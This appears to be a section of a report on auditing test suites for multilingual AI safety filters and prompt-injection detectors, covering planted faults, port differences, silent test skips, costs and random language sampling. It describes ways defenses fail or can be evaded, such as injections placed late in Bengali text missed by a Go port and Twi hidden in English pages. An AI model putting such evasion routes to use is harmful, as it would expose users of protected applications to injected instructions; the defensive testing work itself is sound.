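Test makers may be tempted to adjust the check instead of improving the test. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) planted faults in computer chip designs to audit the tests in RTLLM v2.0, a public benchmark. Of the 46 designs that could be audited, 72% had tests that caught fewer than 95% of the faults, and three had tests that caught none.

All 60 main tests in Bhadra's own suite had seemed to reach the 95% mark, but after two corrections only 46 did. Bhadra had revised ten tests to reach the mark, and seven of these still fall short, partly because the revision had wrongly excluded some faults as undetectable. Someone other than the suite's makers should therefore plant the faults. Any excluded faults should stay on record with the reason, much as *EduPluginBench* (2026), a benchmark for educational software, keeps invalid faults in an audit table.

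AI models vary from run to run, so one run may not be enough to show that the suite detected a fault. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) compares normal and faulty models in five matched pairs and tests whether the differences are consistently in the expected direction. Significance at the 5% level requires all five differences to be in that direction, which would happen by chance one time in 32.

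Planted faults may not resemble real ones. *EduPluginBench* notes that collections of real bugs can complement planted faults. Language coverage already has real examples, such as the WildGuard filter's failure in Tamil. Any suite that claims to cover Tamil should fail WildGuard.

An outsider could run this check on a private suite if its operator accepts defenses from outside. They could submit an English-only filter and see whether it passes, without reading any of the test items. By contrast, Bhadra couldn't audit a benchmark from NVIDIA because its public release leaves out the reference designs in which to plant faults.

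### Test every programming-language version

This section covers programming languages as well as human ones. A vendor may offer the same defense as separate libraries, or ports, for Python, JavaScript, Java and Go, but run the test suite only on the Python port. The other ports can behave differently even if they follow the same rules.

Suppose an injection detector is meant to scan the first 2,000 characters of each document. Slicing a string counts characters in Python but bytes in Go, and Bengali letters take three bytes each. A Go version that slices at 2,000 would scan only about the first 700 characters of a Bengali page and miss any injection after that. Ordinary English letters take one byte each, so the Python and Go versions would scan the same amount of English text.

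| | English attacks | Bengali attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Python port | Works | Works |
| Go port | Works | Misses later injections |

To find the fault, the tester has to run the Bengali items on the Go port, with some injections placed late in the document. Running every language on the Python port would miss it, as would running only English on both ports.

#### Shared test data

Many software projects store their test data separately from any program so that every port can use the same tests. Bleichenbacher and Duong (2016) announced *Project Wycheproof*, a set of more than 80 test cases that had already exposed over 40 security bugs in cryptographic software. The team wrote the first tests in Java but was already converting many of them to plain data that would be easier to use elsewhere.

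The current version, C2SP's *wycheproof*, has dropped its test programs and consists of data files. Each library's developers load the files into their own testing system and ideally run them after every change. The maintainers prefer this partly because outside testing finds flaws only after developers have added them, and sometimes after release. A shared set of multilingual attacks could work the same way, but a certifier would need to keep some attacks private because a vendor could train its filter on the public ones.

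Someone also has to compare the results. The JSON Schema Test Suite, for a standard way of describing data, is also plain data, and a tool called Bowtie runs it on many programs and shows the results side by side. JSON Schema's *Introducing: Bowtie* described a tool that covered 12 programs in nine programming languages, and Bowtie's documentation later listed 24 programs. Unicode's *CLDR Conformance Testing Working Group* keeps a public scorecard for software that handles dates, numbers and similar items in many human languages, and aims to score every library on each new feature.

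#### Skipped tests

When a port can't run a test, the report should show this. Bowtie's *Adding a New Implementation* asks developers to declare which versions of the standard their program supports. It also asks them to mark known gaps as "skipped", with a reason or a link to the bug report, instead of letting the test end in an error.

A silent skip can last for many years. ICU, a widely used library for handling text in the world's languages, has one in its conformance test. In Debian's copy of the test code, *normconf.cpp*, one comparison stops early for any text that contains the small iota written under some vowels in ancient Greek. It records nothing when it stops, so the text appears to pass. The code has a comment to re-enable the test after a fix to the standard, but the same comment and skip were already in the copy that came with Android 4.4.4 in 2014.

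Skipping can also depend on how a developer runs the tests. Go's text library includes a Unicode test file but skips it unless the developer asks for a long run, so a short run can finish without errors even though none of those tests ran.

Leaving out skipped tests can raise a score a lot. ReportPortal's *Passing rate summary*, a page in the manual for a test-reporting tool, describes an option to include or exclude them. If a port passes 700 tests, fails 20 and skips 280, its passing rate is 70% with the skipped tests and 97% without them. A report should give all three counts and list the skipped tests. In a language the vendor claims to support, a skipped test should never count toward a pass.

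### What the tests would cost

At the rates de Wynter and colleagues paid their transcreators, a short prompt would cost about $0.95 to $2.70. Each language needs 181 attacks and 89 twins for each of four attack types, or 1,080 items, which would cost about $1,000 to $2,900. Twenty languages would cost $21,000 to $58,000. The real cost could be several times higher, because jailbreaks and documents with injections are longer than those prompts and a second speaker should check every item. A large vendor could still afford this easily, and smaller vendors could share a suite.

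The costs after that depend on the defense. Rerunning a filter on the same items after every update costs almost nothing, because no one has to grade the results. A model's answers need new grading each time, and people have to recheck the judge when the style of the answers changes. Weapons tests are the most expensive, because the Frontier Model Forum wants people with both native fluency and expertise in fields such as biology, and export controls may limit who can see the items.

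If the budget is too small to test every language well, testing fewer languages is better than giving each one ten items. The table would then have more cells marked "not tested", but a pass would be evidence that the defense works in that language.

### Languages that nobody tests

The languages that matter for security are those a model can process well enough to give an attacker useful help, and these are far fewer than the world's 7,000. Testing all 7,000 would be impractical, because even 61 attacks in each would come to 427,000 items, and no one could find enough qualified writers for many of the languages. The list of languages that matter needs checking with every new model, since an upgrade can add to it.

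Testers could draw a few of the remaining languages at random each time. Suppose a model understands 200 languages outside the main test and its defense fails badly in 40 of them. A random draw of ten would include at least one of the 40 about 90% of the time. The vendor wouldn't know which languages to prepare for, so the most reliable way to pass would be to improve the defense in general.

A filter that can't process Twi will often label a Twi threat safe. Filters could also be able to return "language not supported", and the application could then apply its own rules. An assistant that found unsupported text on a web page might keep reading but ask its user before sending any email. Testers could check this feature with text in languages that the vendor doesn't claim to support.

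Applications would have to use such a label with care. If they blocked every message in an unsupported language, Twi speakers would lose the service, and the vendor would have little reason to add Twi. Language detectors also make mistakes with short or mixed text, so an attacker could try to hide a sentence of Twi in a page of English.
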